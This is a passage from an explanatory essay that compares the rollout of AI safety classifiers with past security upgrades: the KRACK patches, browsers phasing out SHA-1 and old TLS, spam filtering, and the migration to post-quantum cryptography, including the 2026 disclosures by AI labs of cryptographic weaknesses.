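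A year later, according to PortSwigger's *Paper over the Kracks*, most manufacturers had updated their products, but some of the updates were faulty, and Vanhoef and Piessens had found new ways around the standard's official defence. Later evidence is more encouraging. Seiler (2023), in *Vulnerability of Wi-Fi-enabled Devices to KRACK Attacks*, tested 29 devices and found only two still vulnerable, both older smartphones. But these were just the devices Seiler could get hold of, and even if they had been a random sample, the true share of vulnerable devices could have been anywhere from about 1% to 23%.

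Adding a new classifier to a hosted model is usually a repair like the KRACK patch for WPA2, since customers' software keeps working unless the classifier refuses something it needs. The same is true of models built into phones, as long as the phones still get updates. The comparison doesn't help with downloaded weights, because the developer can't update other people's copies. It is also less useful when the design itself is at fault, because KRACK left AES and the rest of WPA2 intact and the patch could keep them.

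### Browsers that refuse old encryption

Browser makers found a way to pressure millions of website owners. When someone opens a secure page, the site sends a certificate to prove its identity. Many certificates used to rely on SHA-1, a formula that turns a document into a short fingerprint. In 2005, cryptographers showed that finding two documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint would take much less work than it should, which could eventually let someone forge a certificate.

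Certificate issuers and browser makers agreed on dates for ending the use of SHA-1, and Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting public SHA-1 certificates in early 2017. Researchers published the first pair of documents with matching SHA-1 fingerprints that February. The change took 12 years from the first warning, but browsers finished it at about the same time as this first working attack.

Browser makers also pushed websites off early versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that they would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1, which dated from 1999 and 2006. In 2020, Chrome, Firefox and Edge began blocking sites that offered nothing newer, or warning visitors about them. The owner of such a site could keep the old software but would lose visitors.

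For most of WEP's life, Wi-Fi had no equivalent to a few browser makers acting together to warn visitors. A laptop maker could have blocked connections to WEP networks, but its customers would probably have blamed the laptop. The browser makers avoided this problem because visitors would see the same warning in whichever browser they used.

Cloud companies and app stores could play this part for businesses that use AI by refusing to host or distribute any product whose classifier is known to fail. That would give the product's owner a reason to upgrade. This pressure wouldn't work on someone who wants an unprotected model. A browser blocks a bad certificate for a visitor who wants a secure connection, but a person seeking help with an attack will avoid any service that checks.

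### Spam filters are never finished

E-mail providers update their spam filters all the time as spammers change their messages to get through, and nobody expects a final version. Spam filtering is much closer than WEP to what companies such as Sangfor do with AI classifiers, because the provider runs the filter, the attackers adapt, and a filter that is too strict blocks messages people want.

Spam filters also show how an imperfect safeguard can work well. Suppose, using invented figures, that a spammer pays $500 to send 10 million messages and makes one $10 sale for every 100,000 that arrive. Without a filter, the spammer takes in $1,000. A filter that stops 99% of the messages cuts sales from 100 to one, and the spammer loses $490. A provider can therefore protect its users fairly well while letting through 100,000 unwanted messages.

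The same reasoning applies to AI misuse that works only at scale, such as automated fraud or propaganda. It is much less reassuring for biological weapons, where a few correct answers might be enough. A provider that compares its classifiers to spam filters should be asked how much harm the 1% that gets through can do.

### Replacing cryptography before it fails

The internet is migrating to new cryptography, and the move began before anyone could break the old kind. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect most internet connections. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations very quickly, could break both. NIST started a competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards for "post-quantum" cryptography in August 2024. Regulators that set deadlines for the change mostly chose dates between 2030 and 2035.

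They started early partly because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, and an upgrade can't protect traffic that has already been recorded. Developers of open-weight models are in much the same position. They can't repair a copy that somebody has already downloaded, so the protection has to be in place before release.

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and its *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) tracks the change across its network. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) gives newer figures for key agreement, the step in which a browser and a server settle on a secret key.

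| What Cloudflare counted | Early figure | October 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic from people's browsers | 1.8% (2024) | over 50% | about 70% |
| Customers' own servers | 0.5% (2023) | 3.7% | about 15% |

The gap between the two rows shows who has upgraded. A few companies make nearly all browsers and update them automatically, while thousands of separate organisations run the servers. The gap doesn't mean that 55% of visits lose protection on the way, because the traffic figure gives busier websites more weight and the server figure counts each server once.

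By December 2026, the browser figure had reached 73%, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Post-quantum key agreement took 28 months from the publication of the standards to reach that share, while WPA and WPA2 together had reached about the same share of London's networks in 2012, eight years after the first certified WPA2 products. The comparison is rough because the browser figure counts traffic and the London figure counts networks, but a difference of that size fits the idea that upgrades go faster when a few companies control them.

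Even so, other people's equipment delayed the browser makers. Google first tried post-quantum encryption in Chrome in 2016, but in later trials some connections failed. Some network devices were designed for opening messages that fit into one packet, and the new keys made the browser's message too long. Cloudflare thinks Chrome could have started its wider release five years earlier without such problems. Chrome turned on post-quantum encryption by default on desktop computers in March 2024.

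Cloudflare also had trouble upgrading its own systems, which it fully controls. In 2023 it asked every engineering team to stop work, list the connections its products used and upgrade them. Most of the upgrades were simple, but some still weren't done more than two years later. An AI company with many products might have the same trouble finding every place it uses an old classifier.

The 73% also leaves out authentication. Websites still prove their identity with the older kind of certificate, because post-quantum signatures are much larger and would slow connections. Cloudflare hopes to be ready to issue a more compact kind by the end of March 2027, but Chrome has to approve it first. A company that reports how much of its traffic has a new AI safeguard could similarly mislead people if the safeguard covers only some kinds of request.

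AI has now made the migration more urgent. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system depended on. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because people were still choosing new schemes and AI could expose the bad ones before everyone relied on them. He made an exception for the case where AI breaks all the candidates.

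In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Both companies believe the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have told the US government but are withholding their methods. Both have moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, called for everyone to migrate as soon as possible but gave no date.

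Website owners are better placed than owners of WEP equipment were in August 2001, because a replacement for key agreement already exists and most browsers support it. Many website owners still have to install it, and in the meantime they depend partly on AI safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening their safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards only have to last until enough people have migrated. But as the companies acknowledge, American labs aren't the only ones doing this research, and an attacker could use a model from a lab without such safeguards.
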